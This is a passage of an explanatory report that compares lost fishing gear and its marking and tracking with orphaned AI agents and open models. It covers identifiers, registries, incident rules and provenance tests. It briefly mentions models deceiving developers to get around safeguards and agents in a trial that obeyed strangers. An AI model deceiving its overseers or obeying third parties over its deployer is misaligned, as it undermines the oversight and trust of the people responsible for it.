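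Answers also depend on who asks. In 2026 IMO members discussed having inspectors survey ordinary ship waste during port checks. Some delegations objected that people would answer differently to an inspector who could penalise them. Richardson and colleagues' interviewers could not penalise the fishers, who signed confidentiality agreements before taking part, but the researchers still suspected that the fishers gave low figures.

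Deciding when gear is lost is also a problem. Under FAO's guidance, traps, static nets and FADs do not count as garbage or accidental losses if the crew released them intending to retrieve them later. A crew that has given up on a drifting FAD can still claim that it plans to retrieve it.

### Counting orphaned agents

No published loss rate for AI agents appears to exist, and it would be hard to estimate one with surveys, as is done for fishing gear. A fisher finds out about a missing pot on the next trip. If the only employee who knew about an agent has left, nobody at the company knows there is a lost agent to report, so a survey would miss it.

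Public indexes of agents list products rather than running copies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), documents 30 prominent agent products and what their developers disclose about them. It is more like a catalogue of fishing gear than a count of nets in the water, since one product may have a handful of running copies or a million.

Internet scans come closer to a count. Censys, a company that maps devices connected to the internet, found more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the public internet at the end of January 2026. In *Silent Brothers* (2026), Censys and the security firm SentinelOne reported finding about 175,000 exposed machines over 293 days of scanning. The machines ran Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own computer, and nearly half were set up to let the model call outside tools. But an exposed machine may still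 have an attentive owner, and scans miss orphaned agents behind company firewalls. Repeated scans can also count one machine several times if its address changes.

Security vendors' percentages for idle and unapproved agents are the figures that look most like loss rates. They make it plausible that forgotten agents are common, but they aren't enough to estimate how many there are. The story of the 640,000 tonnes is a good reason not to multiply these percentages by a guess at the number of agents in the world.

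A better estimate could borrow from Kuczenski and colleagues, with usage and billing records from cloud companies and model providers, which might work in place of vessel tracking. These companies could count agents that are still making requests although no human has logged in to the account for, say, six months. Researchers would then have to try to reach the owners of a random sample to find out whether those agents are orphaned. This method is a suggestion drawn from the comparison with fishing gear, and it would miss agents that run entirely on private machines.

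### Counting unmaintained models

Open models are easier to study because many are hosted on public websites that keep a dated history of changes. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño et al., 2024) examined more than 380,000 models on the largest of these sites and proposed a way to classify how well developers maintain them, based partly on edit histories.

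A lack of recent edits to a model's page is weak evidence of abandonment, though. Developers tend to improve a model by releasing another one, so they may still answer a report of a serious flaw in a model whose page hasn't been edited for two years. Recent edits are also weak evidence of maintenance, because someone may update a description without intending to fix anything. A more direct test would be to send a real question about a flaw and see whether anyone replies.

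Researchers would also need to know whether people still use the model. Download counts help a little, but automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, and a company running a copy it saved last year adds nothing to the count. Researchers can therefore estimate how many model pages look inactive, but it is much harder to tell how many unmaintained models are doing important work.

### From yearly losses to a standing number

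A yearly loss rate does not give the number of orphaned agents or lost nets active at any one time. That also depends on how long they last. If the rate of loss and the average active life are both steady, then:

standing number = losses per year × average active life in years

Suppose organisations orphan 50 agents a year, and the agents keep running for three years on average. The number running at any one time would settle at 50 × 3 = 150. Halving the number orphaned each year would eventually reduce it to 75, and so would finding and stopping them in half the time.

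Very different lifespans can produce the same average. Suppose instead that 40 of the 50 agents stop after three months, perhaps because a payment card expires, and the other ten run for 14 years on a corporate account. The average is still three years and the number running at any one time is still 150, but 140 of them are long-lived. Preventing 20 of the short-lived cases would cut yearly losses by 40 per cent but reduce the number running only from 150 to 145.

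For fishing gear, both factors are uncertain. Nobody knows how many pots the Barents Sea snow crab fishery loses, for example, so Cerbule and colleagues had to use assumed rates.

The formula doesn't work for models if "active" only means that a copy exists. Files do not wear out, so if developers stopped maintaining 50 models a year, the number of active abandoned models would grow by 50 every year and never level off. It makes more sense to count only the years when people still use a model.

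### AI incident rules

Governments have begun to require reports about AI, but the rules in the EU and California concern harm and would rarely apply to an agent that someone has merely abandoned.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, must report these incidents to national authorities, and a deployer who discovers one must tell the developer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a similar duty to report to the EU's AI Office. A forgotten agent that sends a weekly summary to an unread mailbox meets none of these conditions. If it did cause serious harm, somebody would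 still have to notice the harm and trace it to the agent.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Loss of control of a model, which seems close to abandonment, counts only if it causes death or injury. The other kinds of incident are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. Members of the public can also report incidents, but someone targeted by an agent like MJ Rathbun would have nothing to report that fits the definition.

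Regulation 10.6 has weaknesses, but it covers lost gear that poses a threat even if it has done no damage. Under a comparable rule, an agent would be reported once its deployer could no longer account for it, whether or not it had done damage. The first to notice might be an employee who inherits an unfamiliar account, or a host whose messages to a customer keep bouncing. They could often stop the agent themselves, so reports would matter less for finding agents than they do for finding lost nets, but the reports would supply the missing loss rate.

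The developer of an open model is the obvious party to report that it is no longer maintained. Unlike a fisher who loses gear in a storm, the developer chooses when to stop fixing the model, and it could post a dated notice on the download page with almost no effort. Neither law's incident rules require such a notice.

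## Marking gear and agents so that an owner can be found

Crews rarely report lost gear, so a mark is often the only way to trace a net on the seabed to the crew that set it. Governments have discussed marking since 1989, when FAO members first raised it. FAO's *Voluntary Guidelines on the Marking of Fishing Gear* (2019) followed four years of talks that began when members complained that ghost fishing was continuing.

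Engineers are now building marks for AI agents, some much harder to forge than a number painted on a fishing float. But an agent can keep presenting a valid mark after its owner has died or changed jobs, and anyone who looks up the mark may then find nobody to contact.

### What a gear mark contains

*Voluntary Guidelines on the Marking of Fishing Gear* (Einarsson, He and Lansley, 2023), a manual that supplements the guidelines, lists five things a mark can hold: a country code, an identifier for the owner, a date, a code for the type of gear, and contact details. Slides on the website of PAME, the Arctic Council's working group on the marine environment, strongly recommend the standard three-letter country code. The owner's identifier can be the ship's IMO number or radio call sign, or a registration or licence number if the boat has neither. The date is usually the year the gear was new.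 An Icelandic gillnet might carry ISL, a licence number, 2024 and GNS, the code for an anchored gillnet.

Fishers can print, weld or stamp this information on the gear, or attach a barcode, a radio tag or an acoustic transponder. Some use tags made for livestock or rings made for birds. Others identify their nets by the colour of the twine or by a special knot. A stranger can read a printed number but needs a reader for a radio tag, and only people who already know whose knot it is can identify the owner from it. The finder can seldom tell who the owner is from a printed number alone, and has to ask the authority that issued it. The country code shows which country's authority to ask.

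According to Einarsson and colleagues, rules usually require fishers to show where their gear is, and may require the owner's identity on the surface buoys. Rules that require a mark on the net, line or pot itself are spreading but still uncommon. This is a serious weakness because when a propeller cuts the rope, the buoy drifts away with the owner's number and the net is left unmarked.

The EU's detailed rules of 2011 require a label with the vessel's registration on the top row of a gillnet, on a longline where it meets the mooring buoy, and on the ground rope of a string of pots. Gear longer than a nautical mile needs more labels, at most a nautical mile apart. More than 12 nautical miles from the coast, the gear also needs a buoy at each end. The western buoy carries two flags and two lights and the eastern one carries one of each, so a passing skipper can tell which way the gear lies.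 The United Kingdom kept these rules when it left the EU. The European Commission updated the EU's version in late 2025, under a revised control regulation that makes marking a general requirement. The new rules apply from January 2026.

The flags and lights help other boats avoid the gear, which is a good reason for fishers to use them. The label does much less for the fisher who attaches it, because it mostly helps other people after something has gone wrong.

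FAO's guidelines recommend marking every type of gear unless the authorities decide otherwise, for instance after a risk assessment. FAO published a framework for these assessments in 2023. A country could use an assessment to exempt gear that fishers rarely lose or that does little harm once lost, and concentrate on marking gillnets and pots. Slides on PAME's website describe physical marks alone as impractical on gear as large as trawls and recommend managing trawls over their whole life.

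### Eight years of negotiation at IMO

In its 2018 action plan on plastic litter, the IMO agreed to consider requiring fishers to mark their gear with the IMO ship number. Vanuatu pointed out that many fishing vessels don't have one and proposed a "goal-based" rule instead, which would set the result that marking has to achieve and let each country choose the method.

IMO also had to find out whether it could use MARPOL Annex V, which deals with garbage, to regulate gear that fishers had not yet thrown away. AMSA records that IMO's marine environment committee asked for legal advice in November 2021 and that favourable advice arrived in time for a sub-committee meeting in April 2022. For that meeting, the European Commission's *Union submission to the ninth session of the International Maritime Organization's Sub-Committee* proposed an amendment to make marking mandatory. In June 2022 the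 main committee agreed to mandate marking and told the sub-committee to draft the rule. As a short-term measure, it also agreed to prepare a circular promoting FAO's voluntary guidelines.

The short-term measure took almost four years. In 2023 the sub-committee agreed that any rule must be flexible enough for very different fisheries. In 2024 it put off discussion of marking for a year, and in 2025 it invited governments to send drafts.

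The EU's member states, the European Commission, Canada and Vanuatu prepared a submission for the February 2026 meeting at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The Commission's version is dated 21 November 2025. The Austrian Parliament's *13th session of the International Maritime Organization's Sub-Committee* (2025) lists a compromise text from the EU Council's presidency five days later, so the wording that reached IMO may differ from the Commission's.

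ABS's *News Brief* (2026), from a company that certifies ships, reports that delegates at the meeting generally supported a marking requirement but stressed the need for flexibility and the difficulty of applying one rule to so many kinds of fishery, vessel and gear. They finished the circular and asked for more proposals on the mandatory rule. The main committee approved the circular that spring. IMO's report of the session notes that some delegations wanted the sub-committee to put the mandatory rule first.

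The action plan that IMO adopted on 1 May 2026 still calls for mandatory marking under Annex V and aims to complete all its measures by 2030. But it classes marking as a "mid-term" action, meaning that the work may have to wait for further research. The main committee met again in the week ending 4 December 2026. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) describes that session as divided over greenhouse gases. The sub-committee that has to draft the marking rule does not meet until spring 2027.

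### Marking as the price of an exception

The European Commission's draft would get fishers to mark their gear by applying the exception for accidental loss only to gear that was properly marked. A careful crew that loses an unmarked net in a storm has done nothing illegal today, but it would be breaking the law under the draft.

This gives careful skippers a reason to mark their gear before anything goes wrong, but it does less to influence careless ones. Officials usually can't tell who owns an unmarked net, so they can't find most of the owners who lose the exception.

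The condition could also discourage skippers from reporting the loss of unmarked gear, since they would be admitting to an illegal discharge. The Commission's argument that marking encourages reporting may well hold for marked gear, but this disincentive would remain at least until nearly everyone complies.

The draft's better answer to both problems is to check gear before it is lost. Port inspectors could examine the marks on a visiting vessel's nets and find a missing label while the net and its owner were both present. Most of the enforcement would probably have to happen in port. The separate exception for gear that a crew releases to protect the ship, the people on board or the sea would still have no marking condition. That seems sensible, since nobody should have to look for a label before cutting away a net that is pulling the boat under.

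The main objection came from Norway and Canada, which argued in earlier papers cited in the draft that it is unreasonable to expect fishers to mark every individual piece of gear. They have a point, because a boat that works 500 pots and loses 222 a year, as in the earlier example, would need 500 tags at first and another 222 every year. Each tag might be cheap, but someone has to attach it, record it and replace it when it wears off.

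Fewer marks make lost gear harder to trace, because gear breaks up and fishers seldom lose a whole net. Under the EU's 2011 rules, a gillnet 800 metres long can comply with a single label. If the net tears, at least one piece will have no label.

The draft doesn't settle this argument. It requires owners to mark gear "adequately and effectively" and adds that they should follow FAO's guidance, which leaves each country to decide how many marks are enough. If a country decided that one label per net was adequate, a torn piece with no label might still qualify for the exception, although nobody could trace it.

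### What an agent's mark would contain

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session or running agent, an identifier that other people could use to look up information about that instance. The paper compares this to aviation, where an identifier picks out a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about 747s in general. One purpose of the identifiers is to help people find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

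Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted for AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, for instance by making payments or contacting people. They do not propose identifiers for every system. FAO is also selective, but it starts from the position that all gear should be marked and then allows exemptions.

FAO's list of what a mark can hold applies fairly well to agents. The right-hand column is an inference from the comparison, not a published standard.

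| On fishing gear | For an agent |
|---|---|
| Country code | The country whose law applies to the deployer |
| Owner's identifier | The deployer, or an account number that a host can match to one |
| Year of first use | The start date, and the date when a person last confirmed responsibility |
| Gear code | The type of agent, and what it has permission to do |
| Contact details | An address that somebody reads |

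The date on a mark matters more for an agent than for a net. A finder can see that a net is old and fouled, but a request from an agent that nobody has checked for three years looks the same as one from an agent checked this morning.

### How an agent signs a request

Programs that visit websites have long been able to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, but any program can copy that text, just as a fisher could paint another boat's number on a buoy. Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force began working on in 2025, replaces the text with a cryptographic signature. It builds on an existing standard for signing web requests.

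Suppose a travel company runs an agent that checks hotel prices.

1. The company creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. Whenever the agent contacts a hotel's website, its software uses the private key to sign part of the request, including the name of the hotel's site and an expiry time. The request also gives the address of the travel company's site.
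3. The hotel's server fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts or used a different private key. An eavesdropper who copies the request can't use it on another site, because the signature covers the hotel's name.
4. If the agent misbehaves, the hotel knows which website vouched for it and can look there for someone to contact.

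The cryptography ends at the third step. It proves that whoever sent the request had a key listed on the travel company's website, but not that anyone at the company knows the agent exists. The fourth step depends on somebody answering an email.

The signature may also identify someone other than the deployer. OpenAI has used this system to sign requests from its ChatGPT agent. A website that checks the signature learns that the request came from OpenAI's service, but not which customer asked for it. To reach the deployer, the website would have to go through OpenAI, which would need both a record of the customer and a reason to pass the message on. Similarly, if every boat in a fleet used the same number, only the fleet's office would know which boat had been where.

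### Registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004, proposed in 2025 by developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase, sets out a public registry of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Whoever registers an agent receives a token that points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other software can reach it. Two more registries hold feedback from users and the results of independent checks.

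The system is meant to help agents and customers who have never met decide whether to trust each other, and it may do that well. It is weaker as a way to find a responsible person. Registration doesn't require a legal name, so a search may lead only to a cryptocurrency wallet, and the holder can transfer the token to someone else. According to the proposal, the system also can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

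An on-chain entry also survives neglect better than a website does. If the travel company goes bankrupt and stops paying for its domain name, its public key soon disappears and other sites can no longer verify the agent's signatures. A blockchain entry remains even when its owner is gone, and the named heirs in Hu and Fangting's fictional standard would take the missing owner's place.

### Identity inside organisations

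The people looking for the owner of a forgotten office agent usually work in the same building. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, addressed this case in a concept paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked for comments on how organisations should identify their agents, control what each may do, and keep records that connect an agent's actions to whoever authorised them. That month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also began a wider initiative on standards for agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, which makes them more like FAO's guidelines than MARPOL.

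Unlike a port authority, a company can refuse to issue a credential until someone agrees to be named as the agent's owner. It also knows, at least in principle, when that person leaves, because payroll stops paying them. If the company linked its list of agents to its list of employees, it could find every agent whose named owner had left. Naming a team as well as a person would help, although a reorganisation can also eliminate the team.

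Such a list would not have helped with the unapproved agents in the surveys. An employee who sets up an agent with a personal account and a company password never requests a new credential, so nobody asks for the owner's name.

### Where the chain breaks

Someone can reach an agent's owner through a mark only if the agent carries one, the mark is genuine, the record names the current deployer, and the deployer responds. If each condition holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the owner can be reached about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). These figures are invented, but they show why better cryptography alone can't do much. Making forgery impossible would raise the rate only to about 73 per cent (0.9³).

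For orphaned agents, the steps tend to fail together, because the deployer who has left is also the one who would have updated the record. A mark therefore works worst on the agents that most need one, unless someone tested the contact address while the deployer was still there. A registry could test each address by sending a message once a year and publishing the date of the last reply. A more drastic measure would be to remove the identities of agents whose owners never reply.

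Forgery is less of a problem for signatures than for labels, but it can still happen. A thief who takes the private key can sign as the owner, much as the intruder in the Context case could apparently use a stolen token to enter another company's account. Someone could also buy the bankrupt travel company's domain name and publish new keys there, and to anyone who knew only the name, it would look like the same company.

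A genuine signature can also mislead. An agent that obeys strangers, as those in the *Agents of Chaos* trial often did, would sign what it sends on their behalf. The signature would lead to the owner, who is the right person to switch the agent off but may not be to blame.

Leaving the mark off is still the easiest way to avoid being found. An operator who works as hard to stay hidden as MJ Rathbun's did is unlikely to register voluntarily. Marks would be more useful for finding operators who mean no harm but forget about their agents, and judging by how most gear goes missing, there may be many more operators of this kind.

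An identifier also covers only the agent that carries it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it under a new key or without one. Finding out which model produced a piece of work requires other methods, such as fingerprints in the model itself.

### Privacy

An agent's identifier could reveal far more about its user than the position of a lost net reveals about a skipper. If a personal assistant used the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three could combine their records and learn things about the user that none of them knew alone.

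To protect users' privacy from websites, the company that provides the agent can sign all its customers' requests with the same identity, as OpenAI does. Another option is to give the agent a different identifier for each website. With either method, people can reach the deployer only if an intermediary knows which customer is using the agent.

Anyone can read a car's number plate, but only the licensing authority can connect it to a name, and it does so only for certain reasons. A registry for agents could work similarly, forwarding messages to an operator without disclosing the operator's address. Shambaugh could then have asked whoever ran MJ Rathbun to stop it without knowing who that person was. An operator might ignore the message, so the registry would also need rules on when to reveal a name, and to whom. It would be an attractive target for hackers, and for governments that want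 to know what people's agents have been doing.

### Could services refuse unmarked agents?

The European Commission's draft makes marking a condition of lenient treatment after an accident. Similarly, if an agent caused harm after its deployer lost track of it, a law could let the deployer argue that it had taken reasonable precautions only if the agent had carried a working identifier. This is an inference from the draft, and no AI law appears to contain such a rule. The rule might work better for agents than for fishing gear, because an unmarked agent often leaves other evidence that leads back to its deployer, such as a payment record at its host. As with nets, it could also discourage deployers from reporting unmarked agents that go missing.

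Refusing service would have a more immediate effect, since it doesn't depend on finding anyone. A website that accepted only signed requests from agents would shut out the unsigned ones at once, but it can't reliably tell which requests come from agents. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser looks much like a person, so the website must either challenge everyone or let some agents through. Many sites already challenge visitors, which hampered the OpenLife agents. But agents are getting better at passing for human, and people will tolerate only so many challenges.

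A company that hosts agents or sells access to models is better placed than a popular website to refuse agents with no responsible person behind them, because it has far fewer customers than the website has visitors and usually bills each of them. It could ask for a responsible person before starting an agent, which is the equivalent of inspecting nets in port. Agents avoiding this check would have to run on services that don't ask who is paying. If most hosts checked, the few that didn't would attract a large share of the agents that nobody wants to answer for, but investigators would know where to look.

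If every agent had to carry a registered signature, a student with a hobby project would have to register before a program could read a public web page, and the companies that decide whose signatures count would gain power over who can use the web. Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, already uses signatures to recognise agents, and a competitor might reasonably object to needing its approval. Limiting the requirement to agents that spend money, send messages to strangers or change other people's data would avoid much of this and fit Chan and colleagues' view of where identifiers are most useful.

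If hosts refused to run unmarked agents after a deadline, forgotten agents would stop, because nobody would register them. A net already on the seabed, by contrast, will go on fishing whatever rule IMO adopts. If another department depended on a stopped agent's weekly report, someone would complain, and the company would find out who still wanted the agent. This is a crude way to find an owner, and it is dangerous if the agent does something that can't safely be interrupted. A host could reduce the risk by warning customers months ahead and then pausing unmarked agents for an hour at a time before cutting them off.

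## Tracing gear and models after they change hands

A mark on a net shows who owned the net when it was marked. If the owner sells the net, the mark may name the wrong person. A trace is a record that follows the object through sales, repairs and drift. Traces are harder to keep than marks because either everyone who handles the object has to add to the record or a device has to report automatically.

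### From the net maker to the boat

FAO's guidelines cover the gear's manufacture and sale as well as the owner's mark. Under the guidelines, governments should encourage manufacturers to mark gear with their name, the year, the type of product and a serial or batch number, and to link these marks to their sales records. Retailers would record the same numbers.

Suppose a piece of net washes up with a batch number but no owner's label. The manufacturer could look up which shop bought the batch, and the shop could look up its customers. This would give investigators a list of possible owners, but the list would leave out anyone who bought the net second-hand. If a crew had patched the net with panels from another, it could also contain material from two batches.

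The guidelines suggest that fishing companies buy only from suppliers who follow these rules, and that sustainable-seafood labeling programs check for compliance. Under the guidelines, governments should also consider small workshops and fishers who make their own gear. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Ocean Untangled* (2023) describes implementation of these voluntary guidelines as patchy.

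### Tracked FADs that nobody collects

A satellite buoy on a drifting FAD reports where the gear is now, which a batch number can't do. Even so, fishers recover few of these buoys. The low retrieval figure that the campaign group quoted comes from *Report on analyses of the 2016/2021 PNA FAD tracking programme* (Escalle, Muller and colleagues, 2021), which studied signals from 67,074 buoys in the western and central Pacific. The group also gave a figure of 96,599 FADs, but this is the number of buoy deployments and counts some buoys more than once.

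The researchers worked out what had happened to 47,418 of the buoys from where and when each one last transmitted.

| Fate | Share of buoys | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 44.1% | Last signal came from outside the area where the buoy's company fished |
| Deactivated and left drifting | 21.3% | Signal ended at a telling time or place, such as the end of the year |
| Sunk, taken by another vessel, or faulty | 18.4% | Signal ended without a clear explanation |
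| Retrieved | 9.6% | Last signal came from on board a vessel |
| Beached | 6.6% | Last signals came from near the shore, with little or no movement |

These categories are inferences, and the vessel that retrieved a buoy may not have belonged to the buoy's owner. Fishing companies had also edited the data before sharing it, often by removing positions outside the waters of the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), the group of Pacific island countries that ran the programme. But even if other vessels had picked up every buoy in the 18.4 per cent, about two-thirds of the total would still have been abandoned or left drifting.

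Distance explains much of this. On average, the abandoned buoys sent their last signal 1,824 kilometres from their company's main fishing grounds and 780 kilometres from the nearest major port. The researchers concluded that collecting these buoys would be complicated and expensive.

*Spatial and temporal description of drifting FAD use in the WCPO* (Escalle and Hamer, 2023) extended the data to early 2023 and classed 44.8 per cent of buoys as abandoned and 6.0 per cent as retrieved. It defined some categories differently, so the fall in retrievals may not be real. *Stakeholder perspectives and economic and feasibility analysis of options* (Escalle, Moreno and colleagues, August 2026) concluded that successful recovery depends on companies' willingness to share the positions of lost FADs, and on payments or legal requirements to collect them.

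### When a buoy stops transmitting

A buoy can stop providing data while it still works. *FAD Management Options Intersessional Working Group Chair's Summary Report* (2025), from WCPFC, the commission that manages tuna fishing in the region, distinguishes switching a buoy off, which someone has to do by hand, from deactivating it, which the company that provides its satellite service can do remotely. Deactivation stops the data. The FAD underneath keeps drifting and may end up on a reef, but its record ends at the last position received.

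Fishing companies normally deactivate buoys that drift out of the fishing grounds, according to *Update and Workplan on FAD Research* (Escalle, Mourot and Hamer, 2026). The tracking record therefore tends to end just as the FAD stops being useful to its owner and starts drifting towards someone else's coast. The commission's limit of 350 active buoys per vessel probably explains few of these deactivations, because Escalle and Hamer found that 90 per cent of vessels were monitoring fewer than 130.

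Since January 2024 the PNA has banned deactivating buoys between 20°N and 20°S, except those that have been stationary on a reef or beach for a month. In May 2025, researchers also began following buoys that had drifted beyond that zone, with help from fishing companies and buoy makers. Of 417 buoys, 80 had stranded by mid-2026, and local recovery programmes had collected 23. The 2026 paper gives the stranded share as 29.7 per cent, which fits only the 269 buoys from one manufacturer. For all 417 it is 19 per cent, still well above the 11 per cent that earlier tracking detected within the fishing grounds.

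Even an unbroken signal tracks only the buoy, and a crew that finds another company's FAD can replace the buoy with its own. Observers on fishing vessels recorded about half as many FAD deployments as buoy deployments, which Escalle and Hamer take as a sign that crews often do this. Companies may also share buoys among several vessels, and according to WCPFC's report, the service provider knows who pays for a buoy but not necessarily which vessel is using it.

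Researchers can still trace many stranded buoys by comparing their markings and serial numbers with vessel registers and tracking data. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) reports that 47 per cent of buoys found stranded in Pacific island countries and territories came from vessels fishing in the eastern Pacific, which a different tuna commission manages. A wider reporting rule would help, but WCPFC's members disagree about whether companies should send positions within a few days or only once a month. ISSF, a foundation that promotes sustainable tuna fishing, reports that WCPFC postponed the matter to 2026.

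Cancelling an agent's monitoring software while the agent keeps running would be the equivalent of deactivating a buoy. The comparison suggests a rule like the PNA's ban, under which a deployer must keep monitoring an agent until it stops running.

### One release and its descendants

Open-weight models have nothing like a satellite buoy, and people change them far more than they change a FAD. They fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, or merge two models by combining their weights. They also compress models to run on smaller computers by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or removing parts of the model (pruning).

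*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 known descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized, and only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

In an invented example, a software company downloads a model called Alpha and fine-tunes it on medical text. A hobbyist merges the result with another model, compresses the merged model to run on a laptop and uploads it under a new name. After Alpha's developer goes out of business, somebody discovers that Alpha gives dangerous advice about one drug. The laptop model may have the same flaw, but its users may never have heard of Alpha.

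Four kinds of evidence might connect the two models: a hash (a number calculated from a file's exact contents), the parent model named on the download page, a statistical test of how alike the models are, and a watermark that Alpha's developer hid in the weights before release. The table shows the usual outcome at each step.

| Step | Hash | Declared parent | Statistical likeness | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
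| Download | Matches | Stays on the original page | Complete | Intact |
| Fine-tuning | No match | Depends on the uploader | Usually strong | Often weaker |
| Merging | No match | Uploader should name every parent | Diluted by the other parent | Diluted |
| Compression | No match | Depends on the uploader | Often survives | Depends on the method |
| Re-upload under a new name | Matches only if the file is unchanged | Uploader can omit it | Unchanged | Unchanged |

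### Hashes

SHA-256, a hash function, calculates a 256-bit number from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different one. The chance that two different files match by accident is about one in 10⁷⁷, so files with the same number can be treated as identical.

A mismatch reveals almost nothing, because the hash of a slightly altered copy is no more similar to the original's than an unrelated model's is. Even saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. Hashes would therefore identify a copy of Alpha re-uploaded unchanged under a new name, but not a copy the software company had fine-tuned. They also require a trustworthy list of which hash belongs to which release. A hash published beside the file is little help if an impostor controls the page.

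### What uploaders declare

On Hugging Face, an uploader can add a tag that names the parent model and describes how the new model derives from it. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these tags, so the trees depend on uploaders filling them in accurately. Nobody can tell from the site what share of derivatives lack the tag, because a derivative with no declared parent looks like an original.

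About 67 per cent of the models had a model card, the page that describes what a model is for and how its makers trained it. The median card was 238 words long. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". This may have an advantage, since software could record the parent's name more reliably than a hurried uploader.

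Licences also change as models are passed on. Parent and child models had different licences in 15 per cent of 320,065 links, and most changes were from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. When a derivative's licence differed, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. Some of these changes may be legitimate, but a user who reads only the latest licence may never see the original conditions.

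In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined models labelled with permissive licences that people had built into software, and found that 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice, and that notice is the closest thing many models have to an owner's mark. When a model did have both, only 5.75 per cent of the applications that used it kept the notice. The audit left out applications with no GitHub stars and most models with no likes on Hugging Face, so it covers the more popular part of the supply chain.

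An earlier audit by some of the same researchers, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5 per cent of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Most downloads don't involve a long chain, however. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of model downloads went to models at least two derivations from the original. If that is right, most users are close enough to the original to find its page, although undeclared derivatives would make the chains look shorter than they are.

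### Testing whether two models are related

When a model's declared parent is missing or false, investigators can compare the models' weights. Developers start training from random weights, so two models trained separately should resemble each other no more than chance allows. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses both models' weights to calculate a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least this strong if the two were independent.

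The paper applied its tests to 21 models with the design of Meta's Llama 2, 12 of them fine-tuned from Llama 2 and nine trained independently. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values. One of the fine-tuned models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. One version of the test first matches corresponding parts of the two models, so it still works after changes to the architecture and some deliberate attempts to hide the connection.

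Investigators often can't get a suspect model's weights because a company offers the model only as an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that requires only the ability to send prompts. A fine-tuned model's outputs tend to stay close to its parent's, so the test checks whether the suspect model's outputs are closer to those of a possible parent than chance would explain.

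In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 160 real pairs of a base model and a descendant, and on 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test found 146 of the real pairs (91.25 per cent) and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair, so 99.32 per cent of the pairs it flagged were real.

One false alarm in 2,400 is an excellent rate for checking a single suspect, but it would produce many false alarms in a search of the whole site. If an investigator tested all 1.86 million models against IBM's Granite model at the same error rates, the test would find about 133 of the 146 known descendants and also flag about 775 unrelated models. That second figure could be much higher or lower, because the false alarm rate is based on a single error. The investigator would need to check the flagged models with another method before accusing anyone.

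Modifying a model affects some tracing methods more than others. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several fingerprints, which are measurements of a model's inner workings that need no hidden mark. Two that rely on the weights, PCS and ICS, gave clearly lower similarity scores for some fine-tuned models. TrFP, the trajectory method, scored close to 1 for every fine-tuned model and stayed stable after pruning. Two others, REEF and CREF, held up fairly well after quantization. High scores for related models are useful only if unrelated models score low.

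### Which model came first

A test of resemblance can show that two models are related without showing which is the parent. This matters if two companies accuse each other of copying. Li and colleagues found a way to identify the parent by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

If the models were places on a map, with one child a kilometre north of the parent and the other, the witness, a kilometre east, the directions from the parent to the two children would be 90 degrees apart. From the northern child, the parent would be due south and the witness south-east, so the directions would be only 45 degrees apart. The method measures these angles in the space of all the model's weights, and picks as the parent whichever of the two candidates has the wider angle between its directions to the other two models.

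The measure is the cosine of the angle, which is 0 at 90 degrees and about 0.71 at 45. If ρ is the cosine seen from the parent, and λ is the size of the child's changes divided by the size of the witness's, the cosine seen from the child is:

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The method gets the right answer when ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if the child has changed very little and in roughly the same direction as the witness. Fine-tuning usually pushes models in different directions, so ρ tends to be small.

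On 176 language models from 16 families, the method picked the right parent in 95.3 per cent of cases. It was less good at telling a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 per cent. It needs the weights of all three models and assumes they are already known to be related. The "right" answers were the parents declared on Hugging Face, so any mistakes there would also affect the score.

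### Watermarks in the weights

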